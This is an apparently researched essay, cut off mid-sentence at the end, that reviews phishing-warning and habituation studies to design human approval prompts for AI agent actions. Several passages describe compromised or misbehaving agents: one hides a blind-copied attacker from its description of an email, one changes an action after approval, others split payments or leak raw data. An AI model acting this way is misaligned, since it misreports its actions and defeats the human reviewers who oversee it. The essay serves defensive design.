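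A wrong answer alone was a poor indicator of whether a link was dangerous. Participants who had to highlight the domain made a mistake on 30.6% of phishing links and 29.5% of legitimate ones. Software that blocked a link whenever a participant answered wrongly would have blocked nearly 30% of the legitimate links in that task.

People made different kinds of mistakes on legitimate and phishing links. On legitimate links, they most often selected the whole address or the wrong part of it, because they didn't understand what a domain was. On phishing links, 45% to 50% of the mistakes were cases where people named the real company's domain instead of the attacker's. When the page showed people their answer beside the address, they could usually tell a harmless slip from a serious one, and about nine in ten continued to the legitimate sites. An approval prompt based on this idea should show the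 reviewer the mismatch and let them decide, instead of treating every wrong answer as a refusal.

### Different tasks catch different false addresses

The table below gives the share of phishing emails that succeeded with each kind of false address:

| Where the false name is | Control | Address shown again | Dragging | Click | Highlight | Retype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subdomain | 75.7% | 63.4% | 53.5% | 31.2% | 35.1% | 27.5% |
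| Start of the domain | 76.8% | 58.3% | 70.6% | 46.4% | 44.4% | 42.9% |
| End of the domain | 72.0% | 56.5% | 64.0% | 39.3% | 44.4% | 41.2% |
| Path | 72.0% | 55.5% | 59.2% | 36.5% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Misspelt domain | 79.2% | 57.8% | 58.6% | not used | 47.2% | 17.1% |

Retyping had its most striking effect on misspelt domains, where it reduced phishing success from 79.2% to 17.1%. Emails with "googie" in place of "google" succeeded 91.3% of the time in the control group and 10.0% with retyping. For "mircosoft", the rates were 88.2% and 13.0%. People typed the name they thought they had read, so they entered the correct spelling, which didn't match the misspelt address. This accounted for more than 30% of all the mistakes people made while retyping phishing addresses.

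Highlighting was much less effective against the same trick, at 47.2%. Participants can drag the mouse across "facebok" without spelling it, so the task doesn't expose what they believe it says. Both tasks make people attend to the same few letters, but retyping did better because it also made them produce those letters.

Retyping lost most of this advantage when the false domain contained an added word. Someone who sees paypal-login.com can type it accurately, pass the task and arrive at the phishing site. To avoid the site, they would have to know that PayPal doesn't use that domain or type "paypal.com" out of habit. The three tasks gave similar results for these addresses, between 39% and 46%.

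The click task has an advantage here because it can list the genuine domain as one of the choices, but the software must then guess which company the attacker is imitating. The task also did not help with misspellings, so the researchers did not use it on them.

A designer therefore has to start from the mistake the check should catch. Having the reviewer produce the recipient's address is a promising way to catch one wrong letter. But if the recipient is plausible but unauthorized, a reviewer who copies the address from the screen will pass the check without noticing the problem.

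### What the tasks cost

Participants with inspection tasks opened 82.1% of the legitimate links, compared with 90.6% in the control group. Lain and colleagues describe the difference as not statistically significant, but the follow-up found a similar drop, from 93.5% to 82.9%, so the tasks may still lead people to open fewer legitimate links. This drawback matters more where attacks are rare.

Retyping seems to have been the better of the two tasks that appeared on legitimate links. Participants' recorded actions imply that they opened about 85% of those links when they had to retype the domain and 81% when they had to highlight it. Retyping also stopped more phishing. But it took a median of 10 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for confirming an address shown again, and participants found it more annoying than the other tasks. Most participants considered all three tasks useful and not difficult,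 but they were paid and did the tasks only a handful of times.

### A longer session

Lain and colleagues ran the follow-up with 500 people, who had 30 minutes to handle 25 emails, 7 of them phishing. On the emails and addresses that also appeared in the main experiment, phishing succeeded 83.3% of the time in the control group, 69.1% when participants saw the address again and 48.8% with inspection tasks. The tasks still helped a great deal, but less than in the main experiment. Phishing success rose by 13.8 points in the inspection group and 8.8 points in the control group, which narrowed the gap between them from 39.5 points to 34.5.

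All the groups did worse in the follow-up, perhaps because they had more email to get through. The extra 5 points could be chance or an early sign that people were getting used to the tasks. Half an hour is too short to tell, and the researchers recommend using the tasks only now and then, as websites do with CAPTCHAs.

### People who do not know the right answer

An inspection task can show people that a link doesn't lead where they expect, but only if they know the correct address. *Restricting the Link*, by Petelka, Berens and colleagues, quotes a participant who found westernunion-pay.com suspicious but added that "for all I know, that's their actual website." Looking at the address more carefully would not have told this person whether it was genuine.

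The tasks also cannot help when the address is genuine but the danger is elsewhere, such as in a real Google Drive document that contains a malicious link. The follow-up included a related case, an unfamiliar cloud address that began with a string of numbers. When it appeared in a phishing email, 60% of the control group reported it, compared with 82% of people who did inspection tasks and 87% of those who saw the address again. The address was so odd that people only needed to see it. When the same address appeared in an email from a legitimate source, neither step made people more likely to report it, probably because they had already decided from the email that the link was fine. People could likewise approve an agent's action because its explanation sounds convincing.

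#### The results in Germany and Japan

The researchers translated everything except the addresses and repeated the experiment with 300 people in each country:

| | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 74.5% | 53.2% | 82.2% |
| Address shown again | 57.2% | 38.4% | 60.7% |
| Dragging | 61.0% | 43.4% | 67.3% |
| Inspection tasks | 35.0% | 25.9% | 57.1% |

The tasks cut successful phishing by about half in Germany, as in the United States, but in Japan they worked barely better than showing the address again. The Japanese participants were reading addresses in a script that was not their own, and they were older on average and used technology less.

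The click task did especially badly in Japan, where between 71% and 81% of phishing emails succeeded against it when the false name was at the start or end of the domain or in the path. Lain and colleagues suspect that people took the instruction to select the domain too literally, correctly selecting the phishing domain and moving on. If so, the task checked whether they could identify the domain, but not whether they intended to visit it. Asking "Which website do you want to visit?" might have worked better, but the study did not test that wording.

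### What a role-played inbox can show

In *SoK*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2022) reviewed 45 studies of why people fall for phishing. They warn that participants who manage a made-up inbox may be more careful than usual because they know they are in a study, or less careful because their decisions have no real consequences. *Restricting the Link* provides evidence for the second possibility, since 59% of its participants agreed that they had clicked on links because it felt safe to do so in a research study.

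The exact percentages from Lain and colleagues are unlikely to hold in a real office, because the results covered ten emails with links and three of them were phishing, a far higher share than most people encounter at work. The comparison with the control group may also overstate the tasks' benefit, because an unusual screen after every click could have led people to guess that the study was about phishing. The comparison with the dragging task is more trustworthy, since both groups saw such a screen.

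### Delays and forced clicks

Earlier researchers tried simpler ways to make people look at an address. *User experiences of TORPEDO* (Volkamer, Renaud and colleagues, 2017) tested an email add-on that displays the real address beside a link, highlights the domain and keeps the link inactive for a short time. People who used it judged 85.17% of phishing emails correctly, compared with 43.31% for people who had only the address at the bottom of the window. The add-on also came with a diagram explaining how to detect phishing, so the result doesn't show how much the delay contributed.

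Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019), in *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, tested a forced click with 701 participants. A warning beside the link displayed the link's real address, and participants could proceed only by clicking the address inside the warning. Without a warning, participants clicked 76.67% of the phishing links. When a warning appeared as they pointed at the link, they clicked 30.36%, and the forced click reduced this to 8.67%. When the warning was visible from the start, the forced click reduced the rate from 33.65% to 15.64%.

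These numbers look better than those for the inspection tasks, but the two can't be compared directly. The warning read "Fake Website, Don't Click!" and appeared only on phishing links, so the software had already identified the attack and the user only had to believe the warning. Lain and colleagues' tasks also appeared on legitimate links and didn't indicate whether a link was phishing.

*Restricting the Link* compared delays and forced clicks in a single experiment with 1,320 people, using a milder warning that the link "might be dangerous". Without a warning, participants clicked 87.5% of the phishing links. Among those who saw a warning, the forced click lowered this rate from 49.2% to 38.5%, and a delay lowered it from 50.5% to 42.2%. Delays of two, three, four and five seconds did not differ significantly in the main analysis, although an exploratory analysis suggested that five seconds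 might work slightly better. Two participants thought the software was checking the link during the delay, and assumed the link was safe once they could click it. A greyed-out approve button could give a reviewer the same false reassurance.

Petelka and colleagues also showed each participant the warning on one legitimate link, to imitate a false alarm. Participants who had to wait clicked 41.4% of these legitimate links and 42.2% of the phishing links. The false alarm always came after the three real warnings, which may have made people more cautious. Still, the similar rates suggest that many participants were obeying the warning instead of judging the address themselves.

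This may explain why a forced click helped in these experiments while dragging did not help in the one by Lain and colleagues. Neither task has a wrong answer, but the forced click directed people to a warning with instructions on what to do, whereas the dragging task directed them to an address they still had to interpret. A forced click can work well in an approval prompt if the software already has strong evidence that the action is suspicious. Without such evidence, the prompt needs a task that reveals what the reviewer believes.

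Intent checks have a precedent in phishing as well. Miller's *Web Wallet* describes a browser sidebar through which people submit passwords and other sensitive information. The sidebar uses the site they intend to reach to detect attacks. In a user study, the prototype cut the success rate of typical phishing attacks from 63% to 7%, and it stopped every attack on people who used it. It also suggested a safe route to the intended site, so people who discovered a mismatch could continue their task.

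## Keep the task working after many repetitions

The phishing experiments were too short to show whether the benefit of an inspection task wears off. Someone who reviews an agent's actions all day could face the same task hundreds of times a month. The closest evidence on repetition comes from software dialogs. Researchers tested several ways of forcing attention, first on people who had never seen the task and then on people who had just answered the same dialog repeatedly.

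### Retyping a publisher's name

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked people to try out three online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, where participants were told they needed a newer version of Microsoft's Silverlight plugin and saw what looked like a Windows installation dialog. The only useful clue in the dialog was the publisher's name, which was "Microsoft Corporation" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with an extra "i" and zeros for the o's, for others. Participants used their own computers and did not know the study was about security, so the risk would have seemed real.

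The researchers compared a plain dialog with versions containing attractors that directed attention to the publisher's name. In one version, the install option stayed inactive until the participant retyped the publisher's name, and pasting did not work. In another, a yellow highlight moved from the install option to the name, and the option became active after five seconds. The attractors appeared only when the participant pointed at the install option, so they did not delay anyone who wanted to cancel.

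In a second experiment, the game instead requested permission either to store a website cookie or to access all files and folders on the computer.

| Share who approved | Plain dialog | Highlight and 5-second delay | Retyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software from the false publisher | 61% (53 of 87) | 31% (30 of 96) | 32% (31 of 96) |
| Software from Microsoft | 63% (64 of 101) | 60% (56 of 94) | 60% (50 of 84) |
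| Access to all files | 51% (41 of 81) | 27% (10 of 37) | 7% (2 of 28) |
| A website cookie | 57% (47 of 82) | 36% (13 of 36) | 23% (7 of 30) |

With the plain dialog, people installed software from the false publisher almost as often as from the real one, so the name hardly affected their decisions. Retyping lowered the unsafe approval rate by 29 percentage points and the legitimate approval rate by only 4. The highlight and delay did just as well.

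The permission experiment was less encouraging because retyping cut approvals of the harmless cookie by more than half, while nearly eliminating approvals of the dangerous request. The retyping groups had only about 30 people each, so these figures are imprecise. Participants could skip any game, and many may have decided this one wasn't worth the typing. A reviewer who needs the agent to finish a job has more reason to persist, but also to look for a way to turn the prompts off.

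Doubling the delay to ten seconds did not make people more discerning either. Approvals of full file access fell from 27% to 19%, but approvals of the cookie also fell, from 36% to 24%.

### Some people read the false name and installed anyway

After the first experiment, the researchers asked participants to pick the publisher's name from a list. Of the 31 people who had retyped the false name and installed the software, 23 picked it correctly, compared with only 9 of the 53 who had installed from the plain dialog. Retyping had made people read the name, but some who read it still installed the software.

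Some of these people may have thought they were protected. In pilot tests, people who noticed the misspelling and installed anyway often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. The researchers therefore added a line to the plain dialog saying that the software was too new for antivirus programs to recognize. Installations from the false publisher fell from 61% to 43%, while installations from Microsoft stayed at 64%. This was more than half the reduction that retyping achieved, but the researchers considered it weaker than the best attractors and did not test it again. If reviewers approve risky actions because they believe a backup or a sandbox will protect them, correcting that belief may help more than making them read the command again.

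The other 8 people had typed a name with zeros in it and then could not find it in the list. Evidently people can copy a text character by character without noticing what is odd about it. The installation dialog stayed locked until people typed the false name. Unlike the retyping task in the phishing experiments, it did not point out the mismatch when someone typed the familiar name. Showing the mismatch might have stopped some of these people.

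### The same dialog again and again

In a third experiment, 872 people spent up to five minutes answering as many dialogs as they could. A line in each dialog showed how many they had already dismissed, and only the "Yes" button worked. After 150 seconds, the line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The researchers counted how many people pressed "No" the first time they saw the instruction.

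Only 14% did so with the plain dialog, compared with 58% of those who had to swipe the pointer across the line and 73% of those who had to retype it. The plain dialog's figure was similar, at 13%, in a shorter version with 22 repetitions, about as many as the slower dialogs allowed. This version matters because people with the plain dialog could otherwise get through many more repetitions in 150 seconds, which might have made the comparison unfair.

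A purely visual attractor did much worse after repetition. In the first experiment, yellow text on a black background had reduced installations from the false publisher to 39%, close to the 36% for swiping. In the repetition experiment, only 15% of people shown the colored text noticed the changed line immediately. A designer who tested colored text and swiping on new users would have found little difference and might well have chosen the color, because it takes the user no extra time.

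These results may overstate how well swiping and retyping work. Both were tedious, which gave people more reason to look for a way to finish early. Noticing a changed line is also easier than judging whether an action is safe.

### A replication in which attention fell

The 2013 experiment had no group that saw the dialog only once or twice, so it could not measure how far attention had fallen. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added such groups. Without an attractor, the share of people who responded to the changed line fell threefold as repetitions increased. It also fell with some of the attractors, but not with the two that made people interact with the text. The researchers described those two as resilient to habituation.

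Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, reran the experiment with the original software. They tested the plain dialog and swiping, but not retyping. The table shows the share of people who responded to the changed line the first time:

| Dialogs seen beforehand | Plain, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swiping, 2014 | Swiping, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
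| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

In the 2014 study, swiping kept attention nearly constant. In the 2019 study, attention with swiping fell from 55% after one dialog to 37% after twenty. If swiping had kept attention steady, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1.5% of the time. The odds that a participant would respond fell by slightly more than half with both swiping and the plain dialog. Swiping made people more attentive throughout, but there is no sign that it slowed the decline.

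That result is still useful, because after twenty dialogs people who swiped were more than twice as likely to respond as people with the plain dialog. Busse and colleagues suggest that the pool of online workers may have changed between the studies, or that workers may have become more experienced with research tasks. They had also removed a 30-second inactivity limit. It is still unclear why swiping resisted habituation in one study and not in the other. Only the original experiments support the claim that retyping resists habituation.

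In 2019, 72% of people missed the changed line in the plain dialog after only a single repetition, so habituation can't explain much of the failure. Many participants were probably trying to get through the dialogs quickly from the start, as some reviewers of agent actions do.

Swiping also became much faster with practice. In the replication, the median time for a dialog with swiping fell from 32 seconds after one repetition to 4.7 seconds after twenty, compared with 2.0 seconds for the plain dialog. People spent much of the early time learning how to swipe. The faster pace makes the task more tolerable, but once people can swipe without thinking, they may also find it easier to skip the text.

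### When a wrong approval costs money

In most of these studies, participants faced no penalty for approving the wrong thing. Busse and colleagues ran an extended version with 1,236 people to test whether a penalty would change participants' behavior. Each dialog now appeared in front of an inspirational quotation and named the message's signer. Participants were supposed to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown".

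Two groups earned a bonus of either 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents. Accepting a message from "Unknown" wiped out the whole bonus, while refusing a message left it unchanged. A third group had no bonus. (The researchers offered everyone the full amount afterwards.)

The risk of losing the bonus reduced the rate of wrong approvals by about 12 percentage points with the smaller payment and 14 with the larger one, a difference well within the margin of error. Most people who lost their bonus did so at the first opportunity, and those who lost more were slightly more careful afterwards.

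Wrong approvals were 16 points more common among people who had first seen twenty harmless dialogs than among people who had seen one. Swiping almost cancelled that increase, although the estimate is imprecise. Swiping looks better here than in the replication, but participants in this extended version knew from the start which signature to refuse, so they didn't have to discover that the line mattered.

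The low-prevalence effect, rather than habituation, could have produced part of the 16-point increase. About half of the later messages came from "Unknown" after one harmless dialog, compared with only about one in twenty after twenty harmless dialogs.

The study also can't show whether penalties make people refuse too much. The researchers excluded 60 people who answered "No" to every dialog, which is how a reviewer who feared the penalty might behave. Participants also lost their bonus immediately, whereas a reviewer who lets an agent leak a file may not find out for weeks, if ever. Giving reviewers immediate feedback on seeded actions comes closer to the experiment's conditions.

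### Prompts that change their appearance

Another approach is to vary the prompt so that people don't get used to it. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) showed 15 people pictures of security warnings on five consecutive days while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others rotated among four variations: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggling animation and a zoom.

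Attention dropped sharply after the second viewing and continued to decline through the week. Participants' eyes came to rest on each picture an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but the brain scans showed no significant recovery on the last day. Participants habituated more slowly to the warnings that changed. But they were rating pictures in a scanner, so the experiment measured whether they looked, not whether they would have made a safer decision.

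Members of the same team measured people's decisions in a field experiment, described in BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018). Participants installed and evaluated three phone apps a day for 15 days. A warning listed the permissions each app wanted, some of which were plainly risky, such as selling the user's browsing data. One group saw warnings that changed in appearance, while the other always saw the same design. Both groups began by refusing about 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the group with changing warnings refused 76%, compared with 55% for the other group.

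The rate of unsafe approvals rose from 13% to 24% when the design of the warnings varied, and from 13% to 45% when it stayed the same. Nothing bad happened to people who installed a risky app, so some of them may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. A new design would not correct that belief. Vance, who led the research, also advised designers to show as few warnings as possible.

A check can vary the form of the answer it requires as well as its appearance. *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs* describes dialogs that continually change the input they require and make the user wait before responding. According to Busse and colleagues, these dialogs resisted habituation in a laboratory study but would take too much work to deploy in many settings.

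For agent actions, the question in the prompt could be about the recipient one time and the contents of the file another. Reviewers would then be less likely to learn a stock answer, and they would practice checking more than one detail. No study has tested this with agents. Rotating the questions at random has a risk, because the question will sometimes be about a harmless detail when another one is dangerous. It is safer to choose the question based on the action and vary only the wording or the type of answer.

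### Habits carried over from ordinary notifications

Routine notifications can habituate reviewers to a similar-looking approval prompt before they first see it. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people who had got used to routine notifications would also ignore a security warning that looked similar. In the experiment, 600 people sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue". Each person saw one unexpected message, either right after the first picture or after 14 of these notifications.

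For most participants, the message was one of four that appeared to come from the Firefox browser. Two resembled the score notification: a request for the user's location and a request to install a browser extension. The other two, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros, looked quite different. The paper's statistical model implies these rates of clicking through:

| Message | Shown first | Shown after 14 notifications |
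|---|---|---|
| Location request (similar) | 25% | 46% |
| Extension request (similar) | 25% | 39% |
| Saving a program (different) | 3% | 3% |
| Opening a spreadsheet with macros (different) | 13% | 8% |

The routine notifications made people more likely to approve the two similar requests, even though they had not yet seen those requests in the study. The evidence is stronger for the location request than for the extension request, where the increase was significant only on a one-sided test. Few people accepted the different-looking messages in the first place, so their appearance may not be the only reason approval of them did not rise.

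Tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Among the remaining participants, who saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, those who saw it after 14 notifications responded no faster than those who saw it at the beginning. The researchers acknowledge that people may also have become absorbed in the sorting task or learned where to click.

A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment on the same problem. Habituation carried over less when warnings looked different from notifications or required a different kind of interaction. According to the paper, habituation can carry over even when people can consciously tell a warning from a notification, so training reviewers to recognize the important prompts may not be enough.

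This matters for coding agents, which often use the same format for every approval request. A developer who has approved "npm test" forty times in a morning may then see a request to send a file outside the company, with the same layout, question and key to press. They may approve it by habit, even if they have never seen such a request before. An attention-forcing task has the advantage of changing the interaction as well as the appearance. Temple University's *Tuning out security warnings* mentions some of Vance's more playful ideas for important warnings, such as a unique swiping pattern or a hammer for smashing virtual glass. But any of these would lose its novelty if it appeared before every test run.

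### Minutes in experiments, months at work

The experiments on repetition were much shorter than a reviewer's job:

| Experiment | Duration | Repetitions | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiping and retyping (2013) | 150 seconds before the change | About 22 | Noticing a changed line |
| Swiping, replication (2019) | A few minutes | Up to 20 | Noticing a changed line |
| Carry-over from notifications (2019) | About 5 minutes | 14 notifications | Clicking through a warning |
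| Changing warnings, laboratory (2017) | 5 days | 160 pictures of warnings a day | Brain activity and eye movements |
| Changing warnings, app store (2018) | 15 days | At least 3 warnings a day | Refusing risky apps |

A reviewer who answers 100 approval prompts a day will answer about 12,000 in six months. Even if only one prompt in twenty includes a task, the reviewer will do about 600 tasks. The experiments on swiping or retyping lasted a few minutes at most, and the two studies that lasted days or weeks tested changes in appearance.

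Short experiments could overstate or understate how quickly a task loses its effect. They may overstate it because they pack repetitions together and leave no time for recovery. Vance and colleagues argue that single-session studies are a reasonable substitute for longer ones, because attention followed a similar pattern over the five days of their study. But five days of data don't show where attention will settle after six months, and by then reviewers may also have found ways to finish the task without thinking. Anthropic measured a drop in vigilance within coding sessions, but those sessions used an ordinary prompt without such a task.

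An organization could fill part of this gap by introducing the task in stages. A random half of its reviewers could start in January and the rest in April, and both groups could get the same kinds of seeded actions during April. If the January group approves more of the harmful actions than the April group, the task has probably become less effective with repetition. Comparing the January group only with its own earlier results would be less reliable, because the agent, the workload and the seeded actions may have changed since then.

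Such a comparison needs a fairly large team. Suppose newcomers approve 35% of harmful actions and the organization wants to detect a rate of 50% among experienced reviewers. With 10 seeded actions per reviewer and a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same person, it would need about 47 reviewers in each group. A smaller organization could measure for longer or pool its results with those of others that use the same task.

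## Write the question for an agent's action

The decisive detail in a link is always the domain, but in an agent's action it could be the amount of a payment, a hidden recipient on an email, the origin of a file's contents or the effect of a script. Sometimes nothing on the approval prompt looks wrong because the problem arose several steps earlier. Anyone adapting the phishing tasks therefore has to decide what to ask about for each kind of action, and needs a trustworthy record of what the action would do.

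### When the prompt leaves out the decisive detail

Hossain and colleagues distinguish local from cumulative violations. Sending a file to a forbidden recipient is a local violation, because the problem is visible in the request itself. The invoice case is a cumulative violation. Sending report.csv to the auditor breaks the user's instructions only because of what the agent copied into the file earlier.

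Shell commands tend to come with the least explanation, even though a command such as "python3 setup.py" can hide its effects in a single step. According to Wang and colleagues, most approval prompts in production show a raw command on one line, while file edits get more informative displays, such as lists of changed lines.

Telling people to look harder is unlikely to solve this. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. A generic question such as "Have you reviewed this command?" would probably lead people to run the same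 generic checks.

### Four displays of the same requests

Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to show reviewers the missing facts. Their display, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action about to run, and then describes the combined effect of that action and the relevant earlier steps. In the invoice case, it shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. It includes no verdict on whether this breaks the restriction, and the reviewer can open the log entries behind each statement.

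The study had 80 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media. Each used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of workflows with as many as 12 steps. The displays gave reviewers the following information:

- The conventional prompt had a short description of the action.
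- The exact-details prompt added the precise arguments of the tool call.
- The chronological log added the user's original instruction and every earlier event in time order.
- The ledger contained the same facts as the log, organized around the consequence of the action.

| Display | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
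| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The unsafe approval rate was 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. Most of that drop, 22.5 points, came from adding facts. Reviewers using the ledger were also better at telling harmful actions from legitimate ones, not just more suspicious. A rough estimate of their sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.26 with the conventional prompt to 1.77 with the ledger.

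Whether organizing the facts helped is much less certain. Reviewers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjustment for differences among people and scenarios, the estimated change was −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to +3.8, so the ledger may have reduced unsafe approvals substantially or increased them slightly. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with each display. The researchers had not preregistered the analysis, and only 20 reviewers used each display.

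The study varied the information that reviewers saw, but all four displays let them click "approve" immediately, so the results can't show whether an attention-forcing task works. Even with all the relevant facts on the screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, which leaves errors that such a task might prevent. The prompts in the study by Yan also named the data, recipient or amount in plain language, and reviewers still approved about 40% of the actions that went beyond the request.

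The extra information also took time to read, so the median decision took about 17 seconds longer with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. At 100 prompts a day, that would add roughly 28 minutes, which is hard to justify for routine commands.

### A clearer display can increase false confidence

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues built a display for Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant steps. Twelve employees of a large technology company used this display and the ordinary list of steps to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong.

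When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 seconds with the old one. But their overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Their average confidence when accepting wrong answers was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. These are rough estimates from 12 people, who were judging completed work instead of approving actions in advance.

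The green check marks may have contributed to this misplaced confidence. They were based on the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met also got a check mark. Hossain and colleagues took the facts in their ledger from a recorder that the agent could not alter, and reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that the source of the facts explains their different results. Still, an approval prompt should not show a check mark that depends on the agent's account of its own work.

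### How to build an intent check

No study has tested the following procedure as a whole. It combines the phishing results with what researchers have learned about agent approvals:

1. Pick the detail whose change would make the action harmful. Write down a legitimate version of the action, then find the smallest change that would turn it into one the reviewer should deny. If that change is a different account number, a question about the amount will miss it.
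2. Ask for the detail before showing the agent's value, so that the reviewer can't simply copy it. Numbers and short lists of choices work better than free text, because ordinary software can compare them.
3. Compare the answer with a record that the agent cannot edit, not with the agent's own description of the action.
4. If the two differ, show them side by side and let the reviewer decide. If they match, show the whole action anyway, because another detail may be wrong.
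5. Tie the approval to the exact action, so that nothing can change between the reviewer's decision and the execution.

An action may not need a question if the software already has enough information to decide by itself. Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor behind their ledger as an automatic gate, with no human reviewer. In 120 runs with malicious content, the gate reduced the number in which the agent carried out a forbidden action from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The gate could work without a reviewer because the user had written the restriction down. A question is useful when only the reviewer knows what was intended, or when the software can't determine what the action would do.

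The record can also be wrong. The monitor detected 107 of 120 violations when it could observe everything the tools did. With incomplete records, it caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. A reviewer who has answered a question and seen no mismatch may feel safer than one who was never asked. The screen should therefore show where the record is incomplete instead of reporting a match there.

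A separate AI model could write the questions. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes one that reviews each proposed tool call, then allows it, refuses it or writes a question for a person. This could handle actions that no designer anticipated. But the model has to read the surrounding context, and text planted there might steer it into asking about a harmless detail. For common actions such as payments, a fixed question is safer because an attacker can't change it.

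### Tie the approval to the action that runs

Answering the question correctly doesn't protect a reviewer if the agent can change the action afterwards. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited the approval systems in ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents, in *Approve What, Exactly?*. In four of the eight runtimes where they could measure it, the action could change after approval.

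The proposed remedy borrows from European payment rules, which require the code a payer enters to be linked to the amount and the payee, so that changing either makes the code invalid. In the version for agents, a gateway on a separate computer puts the agent's proposed call into a standard form and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes. The gateway creates the approval screen from the stored call, and the reviewer's phone signs the digest. The gateway then executes only the stored call. Each approval can be used only once and expires.

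Creating the screen from the actual call matters as much as the signature. In one attack that Kodathala and colleagues tested, a compromised agent emails a report to the user's boss, as the user asked, but blind-copies the attacker. The agent's description of the email leaves out the blind copy. All 15 language models acting as approvers approved the email when given that description, and all 15 refused when shown a screen created from the actual call. The researchers tested no human reviewers, so this shows only that the screen contained the decisive fact, not that people would notice it.

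For files, the fingerprint (hash) must cover the contents as well as the name. Otherwise, the agent could rewrite report.csv after the reviewer has approved it. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) requires an approval to record the hash of the exact version. It also forbids treating approval of one risk as approval of another unless a policy explicitly allows it. For example, a reviewer who has confirmed a file's contents has not necessarily agreed to send it.

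Permissions can also outlast the task they were meant for. Michael and Roesner let Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents, delete files in a folder. Despite what the prompt said, the old task kept this permission after a new one started, and could still delete files if someone restarted it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing for such failures. A team can change an action after approval to see whether the system asks again, or reject an action and check that the agent can't get the same result another way.

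### Three worked questions

#### A supplier payment

Suppose an agent reads an emailed invoice and proposes to pay $4,850 to a printing company called Hartwell Print. The prompt first gives only the company's name and asks:

> How much do you expect this payment to be?

If the reviewer enters $485, the next screen shows the difference:

> You expected $485. This payment is for $4,850.
> Stop the payment / Pay $4,850

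People seldom remember an invoice to the cent, so the software should accept answers that are close, perhaps within 5%. An attacker could still add a small amount to the invoice within that margin. An agent could also split a large payment into several small ones, a method that Kodathala and colleagues include among their attacks, so the prompt should add up recent payments to the same supplier.

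The more dangerous change is a different bank account, but asking the reviewer for the account number is usually a bad idea. Few people know it, so they will probably look at the invoice. If an attacker forged the invoice, the reviewer's answer will match the attacker's account and the check will pass. Software can do better by comparing the account with the one the company paid last time. If it has changed, the prompt can send the reviewer to an independent source:

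> Call Hartwell Print on the number in your supplier list. What are the last four digits of its account?

This takes several minutes, which is reasonable for a changed account but not for every invoice.

#### A file for the auditor

For the invoice case, the intent check suggested earlier needs two more choices, and the prompt should ask it before naming the file:

> What should the auditor receive?
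> Summary totals / Individual invoice rows / Both / I'm not sure

A reviewer who chooses "Summary totals" would then see something like this:

> You chose summary totals. This file contains 1,240 individual invoice rows.
> Don't send / Send anyway

To make the comparison, the software has to check what the agent did with the raw invoice rows or look inside the finished file. The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues tracks which files went into each new one and assumes that the new file may contain anything from its sources. But a legitimate summary also comes from the invoice rows, so software that looked only at the file's origin would report a mismatch for the file the user wanted.

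This question works best for the person who gave the instruction. A colleague covering for them may reason that auditors usually want details and choose "Individual invoice rows". That answer would match the file, so the colleague would approve what the user had forbidden. The colleague needs to see the original instruction, word for word, before answering. Because they had no intention of their own for the task, the question then tests only whether they have read and understood the instruction, which is still useful.

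#### A deletion command

Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". In a shell command, an unescaped tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that instead. Asking the reviewer to type the name of the item would not have helped, because "~" matches the command perfectly. A better question concerns the effect:

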